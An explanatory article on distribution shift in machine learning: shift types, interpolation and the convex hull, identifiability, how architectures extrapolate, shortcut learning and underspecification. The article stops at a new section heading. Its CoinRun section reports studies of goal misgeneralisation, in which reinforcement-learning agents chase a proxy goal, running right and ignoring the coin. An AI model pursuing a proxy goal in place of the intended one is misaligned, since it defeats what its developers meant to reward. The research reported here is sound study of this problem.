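# Distribution shift: why learned models fail outside their training data, and whether gathering new data keeps them reliable

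## What is distribution shift, and what does it mean to say that a model interpolates?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm receives examples with their correct answers and produces a model, a rule for answering new cases. Spam filters, image classifiers, medical risk scores and a growing number of weather models are made this way. The theory of supervised learning rests on the assumption that the cases a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data, so that each kind of case turns up with the same probability in both. The usual practice of testing a model on examples kept out of training relies on the same assumption. Distribution shift is any departure from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks, as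 when a medical model moves to another hospital or a vision system gets a new camera.

### Risk, support and regime

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a buyer at the market in Groningen who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones before paying. She judges them by colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Her training data are the mangoes she bought and tasted earlier. Each one is a point in a square, labelled good or bad, and a classifier is a choice of which part of the square to call good.

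Behind the mangoes stands a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of measurements and labels, which nobody knows. The risk of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it gets a random case from $P$ wrong:

$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[f(X)\neq Y].$$

The buyer cannot compute the risk, only the training error, which is the share of her own mangoes that the classifier gets wrong. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the training error is probably close to the risk, but all of them require the old and new mangoes to be independent draws from the same $P$. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

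Now let $Q$ be the distribution of the mangoes she meets next year. In Zhao's notation,

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. (It can be negative, if the new cases happen to be easier.) Buying more mangoes from the old supply gives her a better and better estimate of $R_P(f)$ and no information about $\Delta$.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. If the importer ships only half-ripe fruit, the support is a patch in the middle of the square, and hard green mangoes lie outside it however many she buys. A regime is a set of conditions under which the data behave consistently. Dry-season and rainy-season mangoes might be two regimes. Within each season, colour and softness relate to taste in a consistent way, but that relation, or the mix of fruit, changes between seasons.

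### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the rule that links inputs to answers, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. Suppose the importer switches from air freight to ships, and the mangoes arrive softer. A mango of a given colour and softness is as likely to be good as before, but more of the mangoes are soft. The classifier's accuracy then falls to the extent that it was already worse on soft mangoes, a weakness that its earlier average accuracy may have hidden because fewer mangoes were soft.

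Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the appearance of each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. For example, after a poor harvest, half the mangoes are bad instead of one in five, but bad mangoes look the same as they did before. Suppose that 60% of bad mangoes and 10% of good ones are very soft. In an ordinary year, a very soft mango is bad with probability $0.12/(0.12+0.08)=0.60$. After the poor harvest, the probability is $0.30/(0.30+0.05)\approx 0.86$. A model that still outputs 60% underestimates the probability that the mango is bad. A diagnostic model can make the same error during an epidemic, when the disease becomes common but its symptoms do not change.

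Concept shift is a change in the rule. The importer brings in a variety that is sweet while still green and hard, so a point in the square that used to be "bad" is now "good". The old records have the wrong label for that point, and only new tastings can correct the classifier.

The kind of shift depends partly on what the buyer records. If she had recorded the variety as a third measurement, the rule from colour, softness and variety to taste would not have changed, and the new variety would count as covariate shift, into inputs for which she has no earlier example. Zhao says the most common mistake in the area is to name a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable plausibly is.

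A model can also fail badly even when the underlying rule stays the same. In Zhao's toy model, each input has a core feature, which determines the answer everywhere, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the answer with a probability $p_e$ that varies from one environment $e$ to another. For example, suppose the best orchard puts a sticker on its mangoes. The sticker predicts taste well, and a learning algorithm may rely on it because it is a simpler pattern than any in the softness readings. The sticker becomes less reliable when a worse orchard copies it. If $p_e$ was the same in every environment the buyer sampled, she could not have learned from her data that the sticker was unreliable.

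### Rare regimes and absent regimes

People often explain a failure by saying that the model "had never seen" some condition. The phrase covers two situations, and more data helps in only one of them.

A regime is rare if the training distribution gives it a small but non-zero probability. If one mango in a hundred is hard and green, a thousand records contain about ten of them. The classifier may get all ten wrong, but this adds only one percentage point to its average error, which is easy to overlook. The records still contain some information about hard green mangoes, and buying more mangoes from the same importer provides more.

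A regime is absent from training if the training distribution gives it probability zero. A million records from the importer who ships only half-ripe fruit contain no hard green mangoes, and reweighting the records can't add any. The classifier's output for such fruit depends on its design, because the same training data can be consistent with opposite correct answers in a region they don't cover.

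The buyer may not be able to tell from the sample which situation she is in. If a regime accounts for one case in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand will miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. If she finds no hard green mangoes on her list, she has to ask the importer whether the sample just missed them.

### Data that change while somebody collects them

Most real data sets accumulate over months or years, and the distribution often changes in the meantime. Such data are non-stationary. Put ten years of mango purchases into one file, or ten years of share prices from calm and crisis markets, and the file follows a mixture

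$$P_{\text{pool}}=\sum_j \alpha_j P_j,$$

with one component for each regime. Zhao writes the training data of foundation models (large models that developers train on broad collections of material and adapt later) in the same form. The weights $\alpha_j$ reflect how long each regime lasted while somebody was recording, and how much they recorded. Nothing ties them to the proportions that the future will bring.

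When regimes follow different rules, pooling their data can produce a classifier that is always wrong about some cases in one regime. Suppose brown, soft mangoes are good in the dry season and bad in the rainy season, and 70% of those on file come from the dry season. The classifier with the lowest risk on the pool calls them all good. Its error rate on these mangoes is 30% in the pool, but in use it is wrong about all of them throughout the rainy half of the year. Recording the season removes the conflict, provided the buyer realises that the season matters.

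The usual test does not expose this. Developers typically shuffle the file and set a random part aside for testing, so both parts have the same mixture of regimes. The resulting score is a fair estimate of the risk on that mixture but a poor estimate of the risk next month, when a single regime will probably prevail, possibly one that is not in the file. A split by date, with training on the earlier records and testing on the later ones, comes closer to what the buyer needs to know.

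### Two meanings of "interpolate"

Researchers use "interpolate" with two meanings, and sometimes switch between them within an argument. This ambiguity affects a common and reasonable first explanation of failure under shift, that learned models interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

In the theory of deep learning, a model interpolates if it fits every training point exactly. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) defines this as reaching zero training loss. In geometry and everyday statistics, to interpolate is to predict at a point that lies among the training points, and to extrapolate is to predict beyond the region they cover. This second meaning doesn't depend on the first, because a training set has an inside and an outside whether or not any model fits it, as *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of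 Image Classification Models* (2021) points out. For example, a wiggly polynomial can pass through every training point and still be used to predict far to the right of the last one, while a straight trend line may miss every point and be used only for values in between. Calling the model's property "exact fitting" and keeping "interpolation" for predictions among the training points helps to avoid confusion.

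### Why exact fitting need not hurt

Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases from the same distribution. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In classical statistics, an exact fit is a warning sign, because some labels in any real data set are mistaken or accidental, and a model that reproduces them all has memorised noise.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but had high error on new images. With the true labels, the same networks had low error on both the training images and new ones. They evidently have the capacity to memorise any labels, so limited capacity cannot explain why they do well on real ones.

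The mechanism is clearest in linear regression with more features than cases. Infinitely many solutions then fit the data exactly, and the standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, settles on the one with the smallest weights. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of data for which this solution is harmless. The cases vary a lot along a few major directions, which carry the signal, and only a little along each of a very large number of minor directions, where the noise ends up. Suppose the buyer also records ten thousand faint speckles on every mango, and one good mango has the wrong label. The model can fit the wrong label by linking it to that mango's own pattern of speckles. Practically no later mango will share that pattern, so the mistake stays in the model but hardly ever affects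 a prediction. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) makes the related point that swapping a single training case can change the fitted model noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error.

It is less clear how far this account applies to ordinary networks. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than cases. In simple experiments in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), many standard deep networks trained on noisy labels neither failed badly nor approached the best achievable error. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) describes this "tempered" outcome as excess error proportional to the noise.

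Overfitting that is benign under one distribution can be harmful under another, because the memorised noise lies in the minor directions and affects predictions when new cases vary strongly along them. Tang and colleagues analyse this for covariate shift. Roughly, overfitting remains harmless if new cases vary along the minor directions about as much as the training cases did, or less. If they vary much more, the excess error of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of training cases $n$ grows, whereas a method that keeps only the major directions achieves $1/n$. Mallinar and colleagues found both outcomes on real images, using a linear model that fit its training data exactly. Blurring the test images lowered the error and adding noise raised it, presumably because blur removes fine detail and noise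 adds to it.

### The convex hull

To test whether interpolation in the geometric sense matters, we first need to define "among the training points". Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training points whose weights are not negative and add up to one. For the buyer's mangoes, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the dots in the square. A prediction for a point inside the hull or on its edge is interpolation, and any other prediction is extrapolation.

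This matches intuition with two measurements, but not with many. A point lies outside the hull whenever it is more extreme than every training point in some direction, and such a direction is easier to find when there are more dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is below it. The theorem concerns the limit, but as a rough guide to scale, the threshold at $d=100$ is about 11 trillion points. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues therefore conclude that interpolation almost surely never happens in data of more than about 100 dimensions.

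Balestriero and colleagues checked three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger ones). Although photographs have regularities that points spread evenly through a ball lack, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images still fell exponentially with the number of pixels considered. They then repeated the count on random selections of the 512 coordinates in the internal representation of ResNet-18, a network pretrained on ImageNet.

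| Test images inside the hull | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already found that every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull. The test images are clearly outside, but by a moderate amount. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units from the hull, while the hull's diameter is 13,621 and the average distance between two training images is 4,838.

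The result refutes the popular belief that models succeed inside the convex hull of their training data and fail outside it. Practically all test images lie outside the hull, yet image classifiers label most of them correctly.

The result does not support the larger conclusion that the paper's title suggests, that networks are good at extrapolation in the sense that matters for distribution shift. In the theorem, the new point comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and the test images come from the same collections as the training images. In high dimension, a fresh draw from the training distribution is nearly always outside the hull, so being outside the hull is different from being outside the training distribution. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, as when a classifier trained only on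 CIFAR-10 confidently labels a handwritten digit a cat.

### The reply from learned representations

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space. His simplest illustration has two artificial neurons that respond to a position on a line, each most strongly at its own preferred position. On the line, a test position between two training positions is inside their hull. When the responses of one neuron are plotted against those of the other, the line becomes a curve. The hull of the two training points is then the straight chord between them, and the same test point lies on the curve but off the chord, so it is outside the hull.

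To find a low-dimensional representation in real networks, he trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed their activity into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed it. With 8 numbers, and sometimes with 4, the reconstructed activity gave the same classification accuracy as the original. Better networks needed fewer numbers. In the compressed spaces of up to 8 dimensions, almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and in 16 dimensions about half did.

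This does not necessarily contradict the table above. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated the argument and showed that data on a one-dimensional curve still fall outside the hull if the curve winds through many dimensions. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. Yousefzadeh likewise found all CIFAR-10 test images outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer of a trained network, using the network's own coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot instead measured hulls after unbending the curve. Bending a space changes which points are averages of which others, so hull membership depends on the choice of coordinates. That seems a good reason for either side not to rely on it much.

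In the 16-dimensional space, where test images fell both inside and outside the hull, Bonnasse-Gahot used hull membership and distance to the nearest training image together to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance contributed most of the predictive power, and the effect of membership was inconsistent across networks and data sets. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was at risk of being misclassified, while one just outside it but close to a training image was usually classified correctly. The experiments used small networks on two easy data sets, and the weakest networks on CIFAR-10 did not follow the pattern for some measures of distance. Still, distance fits the old intuition better than hull membership does, in that accuracy declines as cases get farther from the training examples in a space where distance reflects what the network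 has learned to tell apart.

That last condition can fail when a regime was absent from training, because a learned representation keeps what helped to separate the training labels and may discard the rest. The buyer's two measurements also discard information. A mango that froze in transit can have ordinary colour and softness, and so fall in the middle of the good ones.

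## Why can training data not settle what happens beyond them?

The mango buyer's classifier also labels frozen fruit, although her records contain none. She cannot use her records to check those labels, because many different functions match the records but give different labels to fruit outside them. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine which function is right.

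### Two curves that agree on the training range

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, demonstrate the problem with the sine curve. The training range runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, which is one full wave. The rival is a polynomial that keeps the first five terms of the infinite series for the sine:

$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

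On the training range, the two curves differ by about 0.0016 (root mean square), or 0.2% of the size of the sine. Beyond it they separate quickly, and at $x=3\pi$ the sine is 0 while the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained two neural networks with the same architecture on noise-free values of the sine inside the range and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. One network received $x$ itself, and the other received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$, known as Fourier inputs. The researchers ran the same comparison on two models that other developers had pretrained, TabPFN for tables and TimesFM for time series, without changing their weights.

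| Model | Input | Error inside the range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | raw | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | Fourier | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | raw | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | Fourier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | raw | not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | Fourier | not reported | 1.0% |

The percentages are average absolute errors divided by the average size of the true values, so a model that always output zero would score 100%. With raw inputs, both the network and TabPFN scored above 100% outside the training range, although their errors inside it did not indicate that this would happen.

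The Fourier inputs work because $(\sin x,\cos x)$ is a point on a circle, and $x$ and $x+2\pi$ give the same point. Every test input therefore falls among the training inputs, and extrapolation in $x$ becomes interpolation on the circle. The comparison is rather unfair to the raw network, since one of the Fourier network's inputs is the answer itself. But the experimenters still had to supply the periodicity, because the training range covers a single wave and nothing in it shows that the wave repeats. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the Fourier network's predictions would have been 99.8% off.

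TimesFM did fairly well on the sine without any help, presumably because pretraining had made it tend to continue waves. When it was given values from the polynomial, it continued those as a wave too, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

A slightly wrong assumption can reduce the error inside the training range. In a related test on periodic functions, Aguilar and colleagues supplied Fourier inputs whose frequency was 10% too low. The error inside the training range was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 obtained with the correct frequency. Outside that range, the error rose to 0.258, while with the correct frequency it stayed at 0.008.

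### How often can a test pick the right curve?

Suppose somebody knows that the truth is one of two functions, $P_1$ or $P_2$, and only has to decide which. She has $n$ examples from the training range. Each carries random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two functions differ on the range by at most $\varepsilon$ (root mean square). Aguilar and colleagues prove that every test $T$ she could apply obeys

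$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}}\Pr[T=k \text{ when } P_k \text{ is true}]\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The left side is the test's success rate in whichever of the two cases it handles worse.

The proof treats the $n$ measurements as a single point in $n$-dimensional space. The two candidate functions predict different locations for that point, about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart. The best possible test picks the function whose predicted location is nearer to the measured point. It errs when noise pushes the point past the midpoint, a distance of $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2$, and the noise along the line between the two locations has standard deviation $\sigma$.

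With $n=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the bound is $\Phi(0.25)\approx 0.60$. No score computed from those hundred examples can guarantee the right choice more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This limit applies to training error and to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing.

More examples from the same range raise the ceiling, which reaches 95% at about 4,300 examples. That is enough to deal with one specific rival function, but a rival ten times closer to the true function would require a hundred times as many examples, and there is always a closer one. Some rivals match the true function exactly within the range. For example, a function that follows the sine up to $\pi$ and stays flat from there on fits every measurement in the range, no matter how many there are or how precise they are.

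Assuming that the true function is analytic excludes such a spliced function, which may seem contrived anyway. An analytic function equals its own power series around every point, and exact values on any interval determine it everywhere. The sine and the polynomial are both analytic, so perfect measurements would distinguish them. But with even the slightest measurement error, other analytic functions also fit the data, and they can take any course outside the range. The measurements also cannot confirm that the true function is analytic.

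Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the bound places no limit on a test in their own sine experiment, where the noise is too small. They checked the point there by trial, using cross-validation in 300 runs to choose between raw inputs, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and Fourier inputs. This selected the Fourier inputs 244 times (81%) and one of the polynomials 56 times. Guessing would have picked the Fourier inputs, the right choice, in a quarter of the runs, so when noise is low, a score from inside the training range carries some information about what lies outside it, but isn't reliable.

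Choosing the function with the lowest error on a thin strip just past the training range was right in all 300 runs. If two functions separate at rate $r$ beyond the boundary, their average difference reaches $\varepsilon$ on a strip of width $\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon/r$. This method requires data from outside the training range, and it rules out only functions that have separated from the correct one by the far edge of the strip.

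The argument differs from the better-known no-free-lunch theorem. According to that theorem, if every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, no learning algorithm does better than another on inputs it has not seen. An assumption such as smoothness removes that difficulty, because it relates the label of an unseen input to the labels of its neighbours. But smoothness does not help a learner choose between the sine and the polynomial, because both are smooth.

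### What each kind of model does past its data

A trained network outputs something at $x=3\pi$ all the same, and there is a formula for where that output comes from. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a 2020 theorem by Domingos about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its training error. In the limit of very small steps, the output for any input $x$ after training is

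$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_0^T c_i(t)\,k_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained model, $f_T$ is the trained one, and $c_i(t)$ is the correction at training example $x_i$ at time $t$ (minus the derivative of the error on that example with respect to the model's output, divided by the number of examples $N$). The factor $k_t(x,x_i)$ measures how similarly the outputs at $x$ and at $x_i$ respond to a small change in the parameters. The prediction is the untrained network's output plus a weighted sum of corrections at the training examples. Far from the data, the prediction is a by-product of those corrections, and the architecture strongly influences how they change the output there. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the randomised training methods in common use, for networks with smooth activation functions (the simple non-linear functions that units apply to their inputs).

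The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces, and in any direction its output eventually follows a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens almost immediately outside the training data. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions there, along directions leading away from the origin, the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the predictions of two-layer networks converge to a straight line in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps.

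A ReLU network therefore cannot continue a quadratic, cosine or square-root curve past its training data. It can continue a linear function if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the error was much larger when some inputs had only been negative in training, or when one had been constant. They connect this with spurious correlation. If camels appear only in deserts in an image collection, some combinations of features are missing, so the data do not extend in every direction.

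The outputs of networks with tanh or sigmoid activations level off instead, because these activations saturate at large inputs. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the output of such a network approaches a constant exponentially fast as its input moves further in either direction. How soon it levels off depends on the weights. The network in the sine experiment had tanh units, and its curve flattened outside the training range.

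It is easy to guess wrong about how networks with other activations extrapolate. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that its output grew in magnitude on both sides, although GELU itself, a smooth relative of ReLU, tends to zero on one side and to a straight line on the other. This is presumably because some of the network's units grow in one direction and some in the other.

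A standard decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and outputs one number for each box. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, so the output stays constant past the last dividing line. The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, which average or add up many trees. If all these models learn from prices that have risen every year, they may fit the past equally well, but the ReLU network will typically extend the rise, the trees will repeat something close to the latest prices, and the tanh network will level off.

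### When extrapolation succeeds

Each of these continuations is right for some process. A structural assumption restricts the form of the answer, and it comes from the model's design or inputs, not from the data. Extrapolation succeeds when the assumption matches the process and the model can use it.

Another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues shows why the second condition matters. It compares two candidate laws, the power law $x^2$ and the exponential $4^{\,x-1}$. They are equal at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and close in between, but at $x=10$ one is 100 and the other 262,144. Models were trained on noisy data for $x$ between 1 and 2 and tested on $x$ from 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both $x$ and $y$ turns the power law into a straight line, and taking the logarithm of $y$ alone does the same for the exponential, so choosing a transformation means choosing a law. When the data came from the power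 law, the errors were as follows.

| Transformation | Model | Error inside the range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| log of $x$ and $y$ (right) | straight line | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| log of $x$ and $y$ (right) | neural network | 1.4% | 83.3% |
| log of $x$ and $y$ (right) | TabPFN | 1.3% | 85.4% |
| log of $x$ and $y$ (right) | TimesFM | not reported | 28.3% |
| log of $y$ only (wrong) | straight line | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
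| none | neural network | 1.2% | 85.1% |

Taking logarithms was the right transformation, but it barely helped the neural network, TabPFN. The Fourier inputs had placed the sine's test points on top of its training points, where any decent model could handle them. Logarithms only bring the test points closer. The training inputs now run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the model still has to extend a straight line beyond its training data. Least-squares regression does this by construction, but TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of outputs it has already seen.

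Someone fitting straight lines could have picked the right transformation here by comparing errors inside the range, which were 1.0% for the right one and 3.2% for the alternative. She could not have used the same errors to rule out the untransformed network, whose error was 1.2% inside the range and 85.1% outside it.

The same pattern appeared in real data. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to $a^{1.5}M^{-0.5}$, where $a$ is the size of the orbit and $M$ is the mass of the star. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets with orbits smaller than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, then tested them on 481 planets with larger orbits. Linear regression on the logarithms recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, and its predictions for the distant planets were off by 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms was off by 60.9%, and one given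 the raw values was off by 79.0%.

A designer can also build the assumption into the architecture. Xu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points of a network such as a road map. The shortest distance to a point $u$ in at most $k$ steps obeys

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\,\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big],$$

where $v$ ranges over the neighbours of $u$ and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road between them. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the part that has to be learned is only an addition. That is linear, so a ReLU network can continue it to larger maps and longer roads. If the architecture adds up the neighbours' contributions instead, the network has to learn the minimum from examples, and it extrapolates much worse. The training maps still had to be varied. The error rose when they had very few roads or very many.

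The choice of inputs can also build assumptions into a model. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity, and it failed on unfamiliar masses and distances. It improved when they supplied the gravitational term for each pair of bodies as an input. That term adds no information beyond the masses and positions the network already had, but it leaves only linear steps to learn. Weather models built on physical equations contain such assumptions on a large scale.

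An assumption that is only partly right may be worse than none. On a periodic function of four interacting inputs, Aguilar and colleagues supplied the correct transformation for some inputs and not for others. The error outside the training range was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 without any transformation. General-purpose improvements can also increase the error on some functions. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined small networks of different depths so that the combined network could take more varied shapes. This reduced the mean squared error beyond the training data from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve, which the standard network already suited.

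Rocha and colleagues go further and claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. That seems right for exact answers at any distance from the training data, but it is too strong for answers that only need to be good enough nearby. TimesFM contains no explicit sine, yet it was only 8.9% off over one further wave, and the Fourier inputs with the wrong frequency still halved the error compared with no transformation.

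### Shortcut learning

In image recognition, nobody can write down the right transformation, and there are far more rival functions to choose from. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's known failures are symptoms of one problem. Several rules may score equally well on the usual tests, and the network may learn one that its developers did not intend. Relying on the sticker on the mangoes from the best orchard is such a shortcut. They note that psychologists and teachers know of related problems in animals and students, so the tendency may not be unique to machines.

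Later papers have mostly confirmed the diagnosis. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews evidence that networks learn easy features when those are enough to get the training labels right, and may then classify an object by its background or texture. It also notes that shortcut learning is hard to mitigate when the collected images share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) still call shortcut learning ubiquitous. They trace both adversarial vulnerability (errors caused by tiny deliberate changes to an input) and bias towards majority groups to it. They also outline how methods from topology might detect shortcuts, but this is a research plan, and there is still no general remedy.

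### Underspecification

Some shortcuts come from the data rather than from accidents of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate model on that data has to use the ink, and every well-trained model would share this defect.

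D'Amour and colleagues studied a different case, in which the training data are consistent with both a good rule and a bad one. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which is the number that sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

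D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at rate $\beta-1/D$, and the case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta=1.3$ with $D=1$ and $\beta=0.35$ with $D=20$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so both fit the early data. In a population of a million, the first pair predicts a peak of about 29,000 people infected at once, and the second about 579,000. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. Epidemiologists address this by using outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

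The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images from ImageNet, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase reflects harder object classes, since the copies differed on 25% of ordinary images of the same classes. A larger model that had first trained on 300 million other images was more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied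 much more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

They found similar variation in medicine. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on the camera types used in training but differently on a new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference.

Underspecification can also affect how much language models rely on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are, starting from five separately pretrained versions of the language model BERT. All 100 were about equally accurate. For each model, they measured the correlation between how strongly it associated occupations with men or women and the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The training data evidently left open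 how much the models should rely on gender, so the amount depended on chance.

Aguilar and colleagues (2026) have since shown that the right assumption can remove much of this variation. They trained a classifier to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on a hospital that uses different staining. Its score, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, was about 0.998 on the training hospitals. On the new one it averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059 across five seeds. When they converted all the images to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, the average rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001. A cruder adjustment, standardising the colours of each image, did just as well (0.987), so the improvement came from assuming that differences in overall colour are irrelevant to the diagnosis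 and didn't require the physical model.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level, must get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. An agent that always goes for the coin and one that always goes right therefore receive the same reward in every level.

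In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They think it could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm. They expect it when another goal correlates with the reward throughout training and is easier to learn than the intended one.

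When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often, and more such levels helped further. These levels turned an absent regime into a rare one, so the two goals no longer always earned the same reward.

Other researchers have reproduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly ran into the coin by chance on its way to the right.

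More varied training did not always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner during training, the agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. In another maze task, the goal during training was always a yellow line, so the agent could not learn whether colour or shape mattered. When the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

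## How strongly does error depend on which cases were sampled for training?

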